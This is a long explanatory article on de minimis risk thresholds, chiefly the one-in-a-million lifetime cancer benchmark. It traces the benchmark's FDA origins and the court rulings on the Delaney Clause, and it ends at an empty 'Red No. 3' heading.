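# De minimis risk standards in regulation, law and engineering

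## What is a de minimis risk, and how is one measured?

A de minimis risk is a risk that someone who could act on it judges too small to warrant action. The term comes from a Latin legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles, and regulators borrowed it for hazards such as a trace of a carcinogen in food. The best-known cutoff is a one-in-a-million chance of cancer over a lifetime. Levee engineers, aircraft certification officials and bank supervisors also decide when an event is improbable enough to disregard. Most of these cutoffs are not comparable, because they measure different things.

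In *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, which draws on a 1984 conference paper, the risk analyst C. Whipple defines a de minimis risk as one that escapes regulation because it is small, and compares it to a driver whom a policeman lets off for going one mile per hour over the limit. Whipple says the idea caught on because chemists had learned to detect hazardous substances at parts per billion or even per trillion, which had been impossible ten years earlier, and because carcinogens were turning out to be common and to vary greatly in potency. Some were natural ingredients of food. Agencies that were legally required to control such substances, but lacked the resources to control them all, needed a way to exempt the weakest from regulation.

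In *Why De Minimis?*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler (2007) gives a much broader definition. He says a decision procedure contains a de minimis test if at some step the official must determine whether the probability of some outcome is below a low threshold, and the answer affects the choice. The outcome can be any state of affairs, such as a person's death, a flood of a certain height, or the truth of a theory about how a poison works. The probability can be a number or a phrase like "reasonably certain". The tests share this form, but the threshold can be one in a million in one test and one in a hundred in another.

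### Five families of test

Cutoffs for individual cancer risk are the classic case, and Adler gives several examples from US practice. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does not require the clean-up of an abandoned waste site if the site adds less than one in a million to the lifetime cancer risk of a person with "reasonable maximum exposure". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the same figure to carcinogenic food additives that no statute bans outright. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) does not regulate a workplace carcinogen if the risk over a working life is well below one in a thousand.

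For substances that do other kinds of harm, regulators usually rely on safety factors. Toxicologists have traditionally assumed that each person has a threshold dose below which such a substance has no effect. Nobody knows a given person's threshold, so the regulator takes the highest dose that had no observed adverse effect in animals and divides it, typically by 100, to allow for differences between animals and people and among people. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the permitted human dose is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. This calculation doesn't give a probability of harm, so the de minimis test is expressed in words, with the regulator "reasonably certain" that no harm will follow.

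A less obvious family of cutoffs applies to scientific models. Infinitely many curves might relate a dose to its effect. An analyst who wants to weight each curve by its probability cannot consider them all, and so must leave out some improbable ones. Adler thinks such a cutoff is inevitable in practice.

Engineers apply cutoffs to extreme events. They find the size of flood that has, say, a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year (the "100-year flood"), design the levee to hold back everything up to that size, and ignore anything larger. Building codes commonly do the same with the 475-year earthquake. The last family, failure probabilities for structures, also accounts for the chance that a levee fails in a flood it should withstand. The US Army Corps of Engineers historically added three feet to the height of its levees, which made overtopping by a flood within the design size very unlikely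 but not impossible.

### What a threshold does

A threshold can exempt a risk from regulation, as at the waste site. It can also trigger further analysis. Under section 112 of the Clean Air Act, if an industry's emissions pose a cancer risk above one in a million to the most exposed person, EPA must consider tightening its emission standards for that industry. A threshold can cap the risk allowed, as when the FDA licenses an additive only at levels that keep a heavy consumer's risk at or below one in a million. It can also exclude an event from a calculation, as when the levee designer leaves out the 200-year flood.

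The first three examples all use the same number, but exceeding it has different consequences. A risk of five in a million fails the FDA's test, while under the Clean Air Act it only requires a closer look. Dropping an event also differs from the other uses, because the levee designer proceeds as if the larger flood could not happen, whereas an official who exempts a risk first estimates it and then decides that it is not worth the trouble, without treating its probability as zero.

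One scheme can combine several of these jobs. In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed radiation rules that would set different requirements at different doses, measured in millirem. The average American receives about 620 millirem a year from all sources. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) explains that a plant exposing the public to less than 25 millirem a year would not have to try to reduce that dose. Between 25 and 100 millirem the operator could weigh costs against benefits, and doses above 100 would remain prohibited. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the agency expected to finalise the rules "in the coming months".

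### Expected value

The usual benchmark for judging these cutoffs is expected value: multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. Suppose a policy may lead to some outcome O with probability P. Write V(O) for the value of the policy if O happens and V(not O) for its value if O does not. Then, in a simplified version of Adler's formula,

expected value = P × V(O) + (1 − P) × V(not O).

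A rule that drops O from the calculation sets P to zero and leaves only V(not O). The result differs from the full expected value by P × [V(O) − V(not O)], so a small P guarantees a small error only if the stakes are also limited. At a probability of one in a million, ignoring an accident that would kill ten people leaves out 0.00001 expected deaths, while ignoring one that would kill 100 million leaves out 100. Adler argues that this makes cutoffs hard to justify for an ideally rational official.

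Expected value also links individual risk and population risk, which regulators treat separately. Adler's earlier article, *Against 'Individual Risk'* (2005), defines individual risk as the added probability of death that a hazard imposes on a particular person, and population risk as the number of deaths it causes. The sum of the individual risks of everyone exposed is the expected number of deaths. A cutoff for individual risk does not depend on how many people bear that risk.

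### The linear no-threshold model

For cancer, regulators commonly get the probability from the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that added risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero, so no dose is entirely safe. For an air pollutant, EPA multiplies the concentration by a "unit risk estimate", which its *AirToxScreen Glossary of Terms* describes as the added lifetime risk from continuously breathing one microgram of the substance per cubic metre of air. If the unit risk is three in a million, then two micrograms per cubic metre give a risk of six in a million, and a third of a microgram gives one in a million.

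Nobody has ever observed a risk that small. For radiation, it is estimated by extending a line down from data on atomic-bomb survivors and other groups that received much higher doses. The NRC's proposal cites the International Commission on Radiological Protection, a standard-setting body of experts, as saying that solid cancers rise in proportion to dose down to about 100 milligray (10,000 millirad). Below that, ordinary variation in cancer rates increasingly hides any effect of the radiation. About 20% of Americans will die of solid cancers anyway, so a few extra deaths per million can't be detected. Cells also repair damaged DNA, so the risk at low doses may not follow a straight line.

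President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to reconsider the model. The agency found no "consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative" and kept the model, but proposed removing the separate requirement that operators keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable". Its finding seems a fair reading of the evidence, because the data neither confirm the model at very low doses nor support any particular threshold in its place.

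The model also explains why cancer regulation needs de minimis cutoffs. If every dose does some harm, toxicology supplies no natural stopping point, and somebody has to choose one. In *Science and Its Limits*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg describes a way to do this without estimating the risk, by comparing the man-made exposure with the natural one. Howard Adler, Weinberg's co-author on the idea, suggested ignoring radiation doses smaller than the standard deviation of the natural background, about 20 millirem a year. Weinberg concedes that any such level is "somewhat arbitrary". By the NRC's calculation, which Pappas reports, 100 millirem a year raises the lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%. If risk rises in a straight line with dose, 20 millirem a year adds 0.07 percentage points, or 700 in a million, which is far above one in a million.

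### Reading a risk figure

Pappas's last example depends on the distinction between incremental and total risk. The total risk is 20.35% and the increment is 0.35 percentage points. De minimis tests for carcinogens nearly always concern the increment, so a person with a "one-in-a-million risk" from a factory still has the ordinary risk of cancer from everything else.

The figure also usually covers only one source, so dozens of sources can each pass a one-in-a-million test even though their combined risk would fail it. Legal Planet's *New EPA air toxics report presents sobering assessment of cancer risk* (2009) summarises an EPA assessment, based on 2002 data, that added up the cancer risks from many air pollutants. The national average was 36 in a million, and more than two million people lived in areas where the combined risk exceeded 100 in a million.

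Standards also differ in whose risk they measure. The Clean Air Act test uses the most exposed person, the FDA's uses a consumer at the 90th percentile, and an NRC safety goal uses the average person living near a reactor. The choice can change the result, since a plant may pass a test based on its average neighbour's risk but fail one based on the risk to someone living at its fence.

Some risk estimates are deliberately high. EPA describes its unit risks as upper bounds, meaning that the true risk may be lower and is unlikely to be higher. A best estimate of one in a million therefore indicates a larger risk than an upper bound of one in a million. Whipple doubts that overestimating risks protects people, since it can push them from an uncertain risk towards a known one.

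The hardest distinction is between probability as a frequency and probability as a degree of belief. A frequency is a rate within a class, such as the share of people with a given exposure who get cancer, while a degree of belief is how confident someone is that a thing will happen or is true. Adler notes that the agencies' individual-risk figures are frequencies, so they describe a particular person only as a member of a class. The figure changes if the same person is placed in a different class, such as one defined by age or smoking habits. The statistician Philip Dawid surveys the competing interpretations in *On Individual Risk* (2014) and finds that individual risk remains "subtle and elusive". For an event that has never happened, there may be no class to count, in which case its probability can only be a degree of belief.

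### Converting one in a million

Time is the easiest unit to convert and the easiest to forget. EPA's cancer figures assume continuous exposure over a 70-year life, and the glossary of EPA's *National Air Toxics Assessment* warns readers not to compare them with annual risks. A lifetime risk of one in a million, spread evenly, is one in 70 million a year, or about 1.4 in 100 million. Among a million people with that exposure, the expected number of cases is one over the whole 70 years. (Expected, not certain: if the cases are independent, there is about a 37% chance of none at all.)

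"One in a million per year" is therefore 70 times as large. Aviation figures take more work to interpret because they are given per hour of flight. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the target for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in ten million hours. The limit for each failure is one in a billion per hour, on the assumption that 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident. The training firm Sassofia (2024), restating the European guidance, says that the figure of 100 was assumed "arbitrarily".

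The table puts several limits on a common scale, for someone who lives 70 years and flies 20 hours a year. The flight rows are calculated on the assumption that every such failure kills everyone aboard.

| Limit as stated | What it limits | Chance over 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million per lifetime | Cancer from one source | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million per year | Death or disease, depending on the rule | 70 in a million |
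| 1 in 2 million per year (NRC safety goal) | Prompt death from a reactor accident | 35 in a million |
| 1 in a billion per flight hour | A crash from one type of failure | 1.4 in a million |
| 1 in 10 million per flight hour | A crash from any system failure | 140 in a million |
| 25 millirem per year | Death from cancer, on the linear model | About 900 in a million |
| 1% per year | A flood larger than the design flood | About 500,000 in a million |

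For this passenger, a limit of one in a billion per flight hour is slightly looser than one in a million, even though the number is a thousand times smaller, because the risk adds up over the hours flown. For a pilot with 24,000 flight hours, the total would be 24 in a million. Each total covers only one of a hundred ways for the aircraft to fail. These figures are design limits, not measured crash rates.

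Even on a common scale, the rows can't be used to rank the regulators by strictness, because the figures cover different risks and serve different purposes. The NRC's 35 in a million is a limit on the risk of sudden death for an average neighbour of a reactor, while the Clean Air Act's one in a million concerns cancer in the most exposed person and rests on an upper-bound estimate. Exceeding the Clean Air Act figure starts a review, whereas a levee builder's 1% marks the limit of protection.

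## Where did the one-in-a-million benchmark come from?

The benchmark of a one-in-a-million lifetime cancer risk entered US food regulation in the 1970s, and published sources show fairly well who chose it and why.

### Virtual safety

Shortly before Thanksgiving 1959, traces of a carcinogenic weedkiller turned up in American cranberries. The health secretary then asked the National Cancer Institute to help determine which carcinogens were safe and at what levels. According to the toxicologist Kathryn Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, the job went to Nathan Mantel, a biostatistician at the institute, who was asked how many laboratory animals a safety test needs.

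Mantel and Bryan (1961), in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, argued that no feasible number of test animals could directly show a dose to be safe. If 100 mice receive a dose and none develops a tumour, the true risk could still be as high as 4.5%, at 99% confidence. Showing directly that the risk is below one in 100 million would take about 460 million tumour-free mice. They proposed defining "virtual safety" as some very low risk, using one in 100 million as a working figure, and calculating the matching dose from an experiment of ordinary size.

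The calculation starts from the highest risk consistent with the result. For no tumours in 100 mice, that is the P that solves (1 − P)^100 = 0.01, which gives 4.5%. The next step places both risks on a bell curve. A share of 4.5% lies more than 1.695 standard deviations below the mean, and a share of one in 100 million lies more than 5.612 below it, so the two risks are 3.917 standard deviations apart. Mantel and Bryan then assumed that each tenfold cut in dose moves the risk down by one standard deviation. Closing the gap therefore takes 3.917 tenfold cuts:

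safe dose = tested dose ÷ 10^3.917 ≈ tested dose ÷ 8,300.

The divisor falls from 190,000 with ten tumour-free mice to 1,000 with 1,000 tumour-free mice, so a manufacturer who wants a higher limit has a reason to run a bigger test.

The assumed slope of one is deliberately shallow. Ordinary poisons show slopes of 10 to 50 or more, and antibiotics about 3. A shallower slope means a larger cut in dose, so the method errs on the safe side as long as the true slope below the tested doses averages at least one, which nobody can test. Mantel and Bryan said the method would fail if a single "hit" can start the disease, because risk at low doses would fall only in proportion to dose. Getting from 1% to one in 100 million would then require dividing the dose by a million, whereas their curve requires dividing it by only about 2,000. They warned readers not to use the method where there was "any suspicion"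 that the one-hit curve applied.

### From one in 100 million to one in a million

The FDA needed a numerical benchmark because of diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that made cattle grow faster and was known to cause cancer. The Delaney Clause, which bars carcinogenic additives from food, made an exception for animal drugs if approved tests found "no residue" in the meat. But every test has a detection limit, so no test can show that meat contains no residue, as Cooper (1985), the FDA's chief counsel from 1977 to 1979, explains in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*. The agency had to decide how sensitive a test must be, and it did so by asking how much residue would matter.

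In a July 1973 Federal Register proposal (38 FR 19226), the FDA adopted Mantel and Bryan's procedure, but with a slope estimated from the experimental data. It described the resulting level as "arbitrary but conservative" and gave one in 100 million as the example. In the final rule of February 1977 (42 FR 10412), the agency raised the permitted risk to one in a million, which the commissioner considered "of insignificant public health concern". The FDA compared this with the average risk of dying in a motor accident, about one in 4,000 per year. But the one-in-a-million figure was a lifetime risk, and the road risk over 70 years comes to about one in 57.

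The FDA defended the benchmark most fully in its March 1979 reproposal (44 FR 17070). Many commenters had called the 1973 figure unnecessarily conservative, and the commissioner had agreed that it was "unduly limiting without substantial compensation in terms of public health". The FDA wanted the highest level that would not significantly increase human cancer risk, so that farmers and food companies could keep using the products Congress had meant to allow. Outside suggestions ranged from one in 20,000 to one in 100 million. The agency admitted that it was "difficult to choose between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000" and took the more cautious figure.

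This choice doesn't follow from the FDA's criteria. If both figures met the first criterion, the FDA should have chosen one in 10,000, because the second criterion favours it. The choice was not difficult if one in 10,000 failed the first criterion. The FDA seems to have decided out of a general preference for caution. If all 220 million Americans of the time had borne the full risk for life, one in a million would have meant about three extra cancers a year, and one in 10,000 about 300.

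In *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington*, Joseph Rodricks (2019), an FDA scientist at the time, recalls that Peter Barton Hutt, the agency's chief counsel until 1975, proposed one in a million after long discussions with the staff. Hutt wanted the risk estimated with a linear no-threshold model. Several publications had shown that Mantel and Bryan's method could not guarantee an upper bound on risk at low doses, but a linear model could. Biologists had also come to think that a mutation in a single cell could start a cancer, as Crump (2018) recounts in *Cancer Risk Assessment and the Biostatistical Revolution of the 1970s*, and this was close to the case in which Mantel and Bryan had said not to use their method. The rulemaking record complicates Rodricks's account a little, because the 1977 rule still applied the new number to the Mantel-Bryan calculation, and the linear model came into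 the rules later.

Changing the model had a larger effect than changing the target. The table shows the factor by which the tested dose must be divided to reach each target, starting from the same 100 tumour-free mice. The one-in-a-million row and the straight-line column are this report's own calculations, using the same steps.

| Target lifetime risk | Mantel-Bryan curve, slope of one | Straight line |
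|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 8,300 | 4.5 million |
| 1 in a million | 1,100 | 45,000 |

On the Mantel-Bryan curve, loosening the target from one in 100 million to one in a million raises the allowed dose only about sevenfold. With straight-line extrapolation, a one-in-a-million target allows less than a fifth of the dose that the curve allows at Mantel and Bryan's original one in 100 million.

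The 1977 rule's data requirements were, in Cooper's words, "wildly impractical" for most of the products concerned, and the FDA was still revising its proposal in October 1985. It issued the lasting version on 31 December 1987 (52 FR 49572). Under that rule, the FDA could treat a detectable residue as "no residue" if it fell below the one-in-a-million level, as the agency acknowledged in 2002. To allow for other methods, the agency in 2012 made "no significant increase in the risk of cancer" the primary definition and kept the one-in-a-million figure as a secondary one. The figure was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026. It is a limit on the risk to the test animals, which the FDA assumes corresponds to an insignificant risk for people.

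### The threshold of regulation

Tiny amounts of plastics, glues and dyes migrate from packaging into food, and US law counts them as food additives however small the amount. Nobody has tested whether most of them cause cancer, so there is no dose-response curve to extrapolate.

In 1967 the toxicologist John Frawley, who had worked at the FDA, proposed a general cutoff for packaging chemicals of 0.1 parts per million of the diet. He used the usual hundredfold safety factor, so he was in effect assuming that these chemicals do animals no harm at ten parts per million. That reasoning only works if a chemical has a threshold dose below which it is harmless, and a carcinogen may not have one.

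The FDA eventually treated an untested chemical as a random draw from the known carcinogens. *Threshold of Regulation* (Rulis 1992) describes the method. Rulis, an FDA official, took several hundred chemicals that had caused cancer in animal feeding studies. Their potencies are lognormally distributed (the logarithms form a bell curve). For each chemical, a linear extrapolation gives the dietary concentration at which the upper-bound lifetime risk of cancer reaches one in a million. If an untested chemical turns out to be a carcinogen, the probability that its risk at a proposed cutoff stays within one in a million is the share of known carcinogens for which that concentration is above the cutoff.

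At 50 parts per trillion, the level Rulis first suggested, the probability that a carcinogen's risk stays within one in a million is 85%. Rulis assumed that one untested chemical in five is a carcinogen, so the overall chance of exceeding one in a million is 0.2 × 0.15, or 3%. At one part per billion, 20 times higher, the 85% falls to roughly 50%, and the overall chance rises to about 10%.

A cutoff that covered even the most potent carcinogens, such as dioxin, would have been so low that no chemical could have qualified. A cutoff of 50 parts per trillion would also have been hard to use, because chemists could not routinely measure much below 100 parts per trillion. Rulis therefore favoured 0.5 parts per billion, about midway between the limit of measurement and the point where the odds became even, as a "reasonable balance between necessary conservatism and practical utility".

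Rulis's figures can be used to estimate the risk that this balance leaves. On a linear model, the 15% of carcinogens that exceed one in a million at 50 parts per trillion would exceed ten in a million at ten times the concentration. That leaves a 3% chance that an untested chemical at the cutoff has an upper-bound risk above ten in a million. When the FDA adopted 0.5 parts per billion in 1995 (60 FR 36582), it reduced this chance somewhat by excluding known carcinogens and chemicals whose structure makes them suspect. A notification programme has since largely replaced the exemption procedure, according to *Low Dietary Exposure*, a guide on PackagingLaw.com, but the FDA built the analysis behind the threshold into the programme's guidelines.

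Agency staff typically spent 250 to 500 hours reviewing a full petition for a packaging chemical, but in a 1989 trial they decided 35 threshold cases in an average of 3.4 hours each.

### Comparison with nature

Howard Adler and Alvin Weinberg proposed their comparison with natural background radiation in 1978. Weinberg argues that the human species has always lived with cosmic rays and survived, so the natural dose can't be very harmful, and that nobody could ever detect the effect of a small addition to it. In 1980 a Swedish researcher, Westermark, extended the idea to natural carcinogens such as arsenic, chromium and beryllium, with a cutoff at perhaps 10% of the natural level.

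The argument from survival is weak because a species can survive very well while some of its members get cancer at seventy. On the linear model, the cutoff of 20 millirem a year is about 700 times looser than the FDA's. Radiation experts themselves later chose a stricter "negligible" level of one in ten million per year, or about seven in a million over a lifetime. *De Minimis Risk* (1987), edited by Whipple, presents this level alongside the FDA's figure. The criterion also cannot be applied to a synthetic chemical like DES, which has no natural level.

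Where people already have some background exposure to a substance, regulators can compare the added exposure with that background and also apply the one-in-a-million benchmark. In 1980 the FDA approved lead acetate, a carcinogen in animals, for use in hair dye. Cooper reports that each application added half a microgram of lead to the blood, which normally contains 35 micrograms or more, and that the agency also estimated the lifetime cancer risk at well below one in a million.

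### Is the number arbitrary?

Kelly looked for the scientific basis of one in a million by telephoning the agencies that used it, along with former officials, environmental groups and law firms, but nobody could cite a source. One official said "My mind is a complete blank", and another thought it was the chance of being struck by lightning. Mantel replied "We just pulled it out of a hat" when Kelly asked how he had arrived at the original figure of one in 100 million.

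Kelly overstates the absence of debate. She writes that the FDA received only two comments on its proposed rules, but in 1979 the agency referred to "many comments" against the 1973 figure. She is right on the main point, and the FDA never claimed to have derived the number from science.

A round, conventional number is still defensible. Mantel and Bryan pointed out that refusing to name any acceptable risk can be more dangerous than naming one, because regulators then tend to accept "no tumours in 100 animals" as proof of safety, and that result is compatible with a risk of 4.5%. Choosing a more exact target, such as one in 700,000 instead of one in a million, would make little practical difference, because replacing the curve with a straight line in the example above changes the permitted dose by a factor of about 40. The order of magnitude does matter, and the FDA had reasons for its choice.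 It thought one in 100 million would keep useful products off the market for almost no gain in health, and it preferred to be cautious about allowing one in 10,000.

Kelly's better objection is that other agencies, including the EPA at hazardous waste sites, later used the number as a target. The FDA had meant it as a level that was "essentially zero", below which a residue needed no further thought, and said explicitly that it was not defining an acceptable level of residues in meat. Kelly compares using it as a target to setting a motorway speed limit of one mile per hour, a speed at which a car is as good as stationary. The FDA had weighed its figure against the loss of some cattle drugs and food additives, and had no reason to consider the cost of cleaning contaminated soil to the same standard.

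## When does the law let an agency ignore a trivial risk?

An agency needs legal authority to ignore a risk it considers trivial, because Congress may have ordered it to regulate the hazard however small the risk. US courts usually find that authority in the maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles". They assume that Congress did not mean a statute to cover trifles unless the statute or its history shows otherwise. Courts have found that Congress did mean to cover even trivial risks from carcinogens added to food, drugs and cosmetics.

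### A presumption in favour of exemptions

In a private lawsuit, the maxim lets a judge throw out a claim over a trivial loss. The federal appeals court in Washington turned it into a rule for reading statutes in *Alabama Power Co. v. Costle* (1979), a challenge to EPA's rules for new sources of pollution in areas with clean air. Judge Harold Leventhal wrote that "unless Congress has been extraordinarily rigid", an agency can probably exempt something if regulating it would bring "a gain of trivial or no value". In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), Judge Stephen Williams of the same court called this "virtually a presumption" in favour of the exemption. Such exemptions save agencies' time for more important matters and avoid "absurd or futile results" when a statute's literal words would impose pointless burdens.

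The presumption doesn't allow an agency to exempt something merely because the costs of regulating it exceed the benefits. A rule that costs $500 million and prevents five deaths might fail a cost-benefit test, but five deaths are not trivial. The exemption must also serve the statute's purpose.

The Supreme Court endorsed the de minimis maxim in *Wisconsin Department of Revenue v. William Wrigley, Jr., Co.* (1992). Federal law stops a state from taxing an out-of-state company's income if the company only solicits orders there. Wrigley's salespeople in Wisconsin also replaced shopkeepers' stale gum. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that Congress legislates against the background of the maxim, so a trivial extra activity would not make a company lose its immunity. He judged triviality by the purpose of the rule, and Wrigley lost because it replaced gum as a regular policy and kept several thousand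 dollars' worth in the state to do so, which gave it a real additional connection with Wisconsin.

EPA lost a similar argument in *Waterkeeper Alliance v. EPA* (2017). Federal law requires anyone who releases more than a set amount of a hazardous substance to report it. In 2008 EPA excused most farms from reporting the ammonia and hydrogen sulfide that rise from animal waste, saying it would hardly ever act on such a report. Williams, again writing for the court, found that the reports were useful. Stirring a manure pit, for instance, can release enough gas to kill people. The court struck down the exemption, and Congress restored much of it the next year.

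Agencies could once also defend an exemption under the *Chevron* doctrine of 1984, which required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if the judges would have read it differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves which reading is best. The presumption from *Alabama Power* should survive, since it is older than *Chevron* and judges apply it as their own rule of interpretation. But where a statute is unclear, an agency must now persuade the court that Congress left room for the exemption, unless Congress delegated that choice to the agency.

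### The Delaney Clauses

Congress passed three nearly identical bans on carcinogens, named after Representative James Delaney of New York, for food additives (1958), colour additives (1960) and animal drugs (1968). Each forbids the FDA to approve a substance it has found to "induce cancer in man or animal". The FDA's parent department at first opposed the 1958 clause, and later maintained that the law meant the same with or without it. Merrill (1988), who was the FDA's chief counsel in the mid-1970s, finds this puzzling in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*, because the department actively sought the clause for colours two years later.

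Under the clause, if the FDA finds that an additive causes cancer, it must refuse approval. Only that finding involves scientific judgement. Pathologists decide which lesions are tumours and whether the dosed animals have more of them than the undosed animals, and the FDA can reject a badly designed test. Once the FDA has made the finding, it cannot consider how much of the additive people will consume.

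Courts have given the FDA some flexibility in deciding what the ban covers. In *Monsanto v. Kennedy* (1979), the federal appeals court in Washington said the FDA could decide that a chemical migrating from a bottle into a drink was not a "food additive" if the amount was negligible. In *Scott v. FDA* (1984), another appeals court let the FDA approve a green dye containing a carcinogenic impurity, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in tests. A company may therefore sell a dye that contains a trace of a carcinogen as an impurity, even though it could not sell the same trace of that carcinogen as a dye.

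Congress itself wrote the "no residue" exception for animal drugs, known as the DES proviso, which also requires that the drug not harm the animals. The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995) traces its history. The administration had told Congress that the Delaney Clause was "needlessly stringent" for drugs that leave no residue in the meat. Representative Leonor Sullivan replied that better tests would one day find residues that older ones had missed. This had already happened with hormone-treated chickens, and the government had spent $10 million removing them from the market. The House rejected her amendment to delete the proviso and passed the proviso in 1962.

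The Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, considered how far the FDA could take risk into account when applying the proviso. It concluded that the FDA may reject a test too crude to detect a significant risk, and need not require the most sensitive test available. But once an approved test has detected a residue, the FDA may not treat it as "no residue". The FDA's one-in-a-million definition had allowed this since 1987. The agency dropped that definition in 2002.

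Whether a drug is legal can therefore depend on which test the FDA approves. Suppose a drug reaches the one-in-a-million risk level at one part per billion, and the meat contains half that concentration. The drug is legal if the approved test detects nothing below one part per billion, but illegal if the approved test is ten times as sensitive. The Office of Legal Counsel conceded that a suitably insensitive test might have the same practical effect as the definition the office had rejected, but thought the FDA had to follow the procedure Congress had chosen.

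### Public Citizen v. Young

In August 1986 the FDA approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for cosmetics applied to the skin, although both had caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated the lifetime cancer risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk". Congress had not written an exception for trivial risks, but the FDA claimed "inherent authority" to disregard them and indicated that any lifetime risk below one in a million would qualify. It admitted that a "strictly literal application" of the clause would forbid both dyes. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued.

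The court accepted the risk estimates and agreed that the risks were trivial. Williams borrowed two comparisons from the cosmetics industry's trade association. A person who eats one peanut every 250 days, each with the permitted amount of aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, runs a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of liver cancer. Spending 1,000 minutes a year in Denver instead of Washington also carries a one-in-a-million risk, because Denver is higher and gets more cosmic radiation. The red dye carried a ninth of that risk, and the orange dye 1/19,000 of it.

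Those comparisons concern one user at a time. The Justice Department's *Brief For The Federal Respondents In Opposition*, filed in March 1988 when the industry appealed to the Supreme Court, went further and argued that in all likelihood nobody would ever get cancer from either dye. This is easy to accept for the orange dye, since if all 240 million Americans of the time had borne the full estimated risk, the expected number of cases would have been about 0.01. The same calculation for the red dye gives about 27 cases, so the claim depends on real use being much lower or the estimate being much too high. The Justice Department argued that the estimate was too high because the FDA had made a worst-case assumption at every stage.

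Williams then considered whether the reasons for the presumption applied. He found saving the agency's effort "of dubious relevance", because the FDA could show that the risk was trivial only by completing the animal tests and then doing a risk assessment, which was more work than a ban would have required. This reasoning applies when an agency has to prove triviality one substance at a time. A general cutoff can save a great deal of work, as the FDA's later threshold for packaging chemicals did, but that threshold did not cover known carcinogens.

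The court gave more weight to the effect on safety. Dyes that don't cause cancer need only meet the ordinary safety standard, which allows some risk. A manufacturer barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a risk of one in 20 million might switch to a toxic but noncarcinogenic one with a risk of one in ten million, so the ban would double the risk. Williams called this "a clear loss for safety". The numbers are hypothetical, but the law doesn't prevent such a switch.

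The court nevertheless ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance". The clause's wording was rigid, and a neighboring provision required the FDA to weigh exposure and other factors for every other kind of hazard. The legislative history was even less favorable to the FDA. In 1960 a House committee heard scientists propose letting the government approve a minute amount of a carcinogen if experts thought it probably harmless, which is close to what the FDA did in 1986. The committee rejected the idea because it would weaken the clause. It relied on the health secretary, Arthur Flemming, who had testified that nobody could say how to set a safe dose of a carcinogen. Flemming promised to come back to Congress if the science changed.

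The FDA's defenders pointed out that estimating a very small risk is different from claiming that a dose is perfectly safe. Williams agreed, but thought this weakened their case. If Congress had refused to allow doses that experts believed harmless, it could hardly have meant to allow doses that they believed slightly harmful. The committee had also foreseen better science, and wanted Congress to decide what to do about it. That weakens the argument that Congress refused because scientists in 1960 had no way of judging low doses, whereas by 1986 they could at least put a ceiling on the risk.

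During the lawsuit the FDA also argued that "induce cancer" was a term of art, and that a substance posing only a trivial risk did not induce cancer in the legal sense. The court saw this as the same exception under a different name. It found Congress's intention clear and gave the FDA's reading no deference, so the end of *Chevron* would not have changed the result.

Williams also thought Congress's choice was understandable. Cancer was killing about 250,000 Americans a year, and the public was afraid of it. Banning a few dyes seemed a small loss, and Delaney had told the hearings that colours had "no value at all, except so-called eye appeal". If the rule turned out badly, Congress could change it. Williams wrote that the time to do so "may well have arrived", but that the court could not "provide the desired escape".

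The Justice Department was "troubled" by some implications of the ruling but advised the Supreme Court not to hear the case, and the Court declined to hear it. In July 1988 the FDA removed Red No. 19 from its list of approved colours (FDA 1988).

### Pesticides and the 1996 compromise

The ruling covered only colours, and Williams left open whether the clause for food additives was equally strict, since a ban on ordinary foods would cost far more. The federal appeals court in San Francisco decided that it was in *Les v. Reilly* (1992). EPA had refused to revoke its approval of certain carcinogenic pesticides in processed food because it considered the risks de minimis. The court held that Congress had meant to ban every carcinogenic food additive, "regardless of amount or significance of risk".

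Turner (1998) points out in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated* that the decision did not ban all traces of such pesticides. If EPA allowed two parts per million of a pesticide on raw tomatoes, tomato paste could also contain two parts per million. If boiling the tomatoes down raised the concentration to six, the law treated the residue as a food additive and the Delaney Clause applied. Critics called this the "Delaney Paradox" because EPA could weigh benefits against risks when it set the limit for the raw crop, but not for the paste. Turner, a lawyer who supports the clause, argues that there was no paradox because raw and processed foods had the same limit. But the limit was a concentration, and people may eat much less paste than fresh tomato, so a residue in the paste could be illegal yet pose less risk than the residue EPA allowed on the raw crop.

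Congress removed the problem with the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which took all pesticide residues out of the definition of "food additive", so the Delaney Clause no longer covers them. Residues in raw and processed food must now meet a single standard, a "reasonable certainty of no harm". According to Turner, Congress explained in report language that for cancer this meant a lifetime risk of one in a million. The Act also added a tenfold safety margin for infants and children.

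Congress did not repeal the Delaney Clause, although many newspapers reported that it had. A separate bill would have replaced the ban on other additives with a standard of "negligible or insignificant risk", but it never came to a vote in committee. Environmental groups were divided over the compromise. The Vermont group Food and Water objected that "'No Cancer' is always a better rallying cry than 'A Little Bit of Cancer.'"

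### Red No. 3

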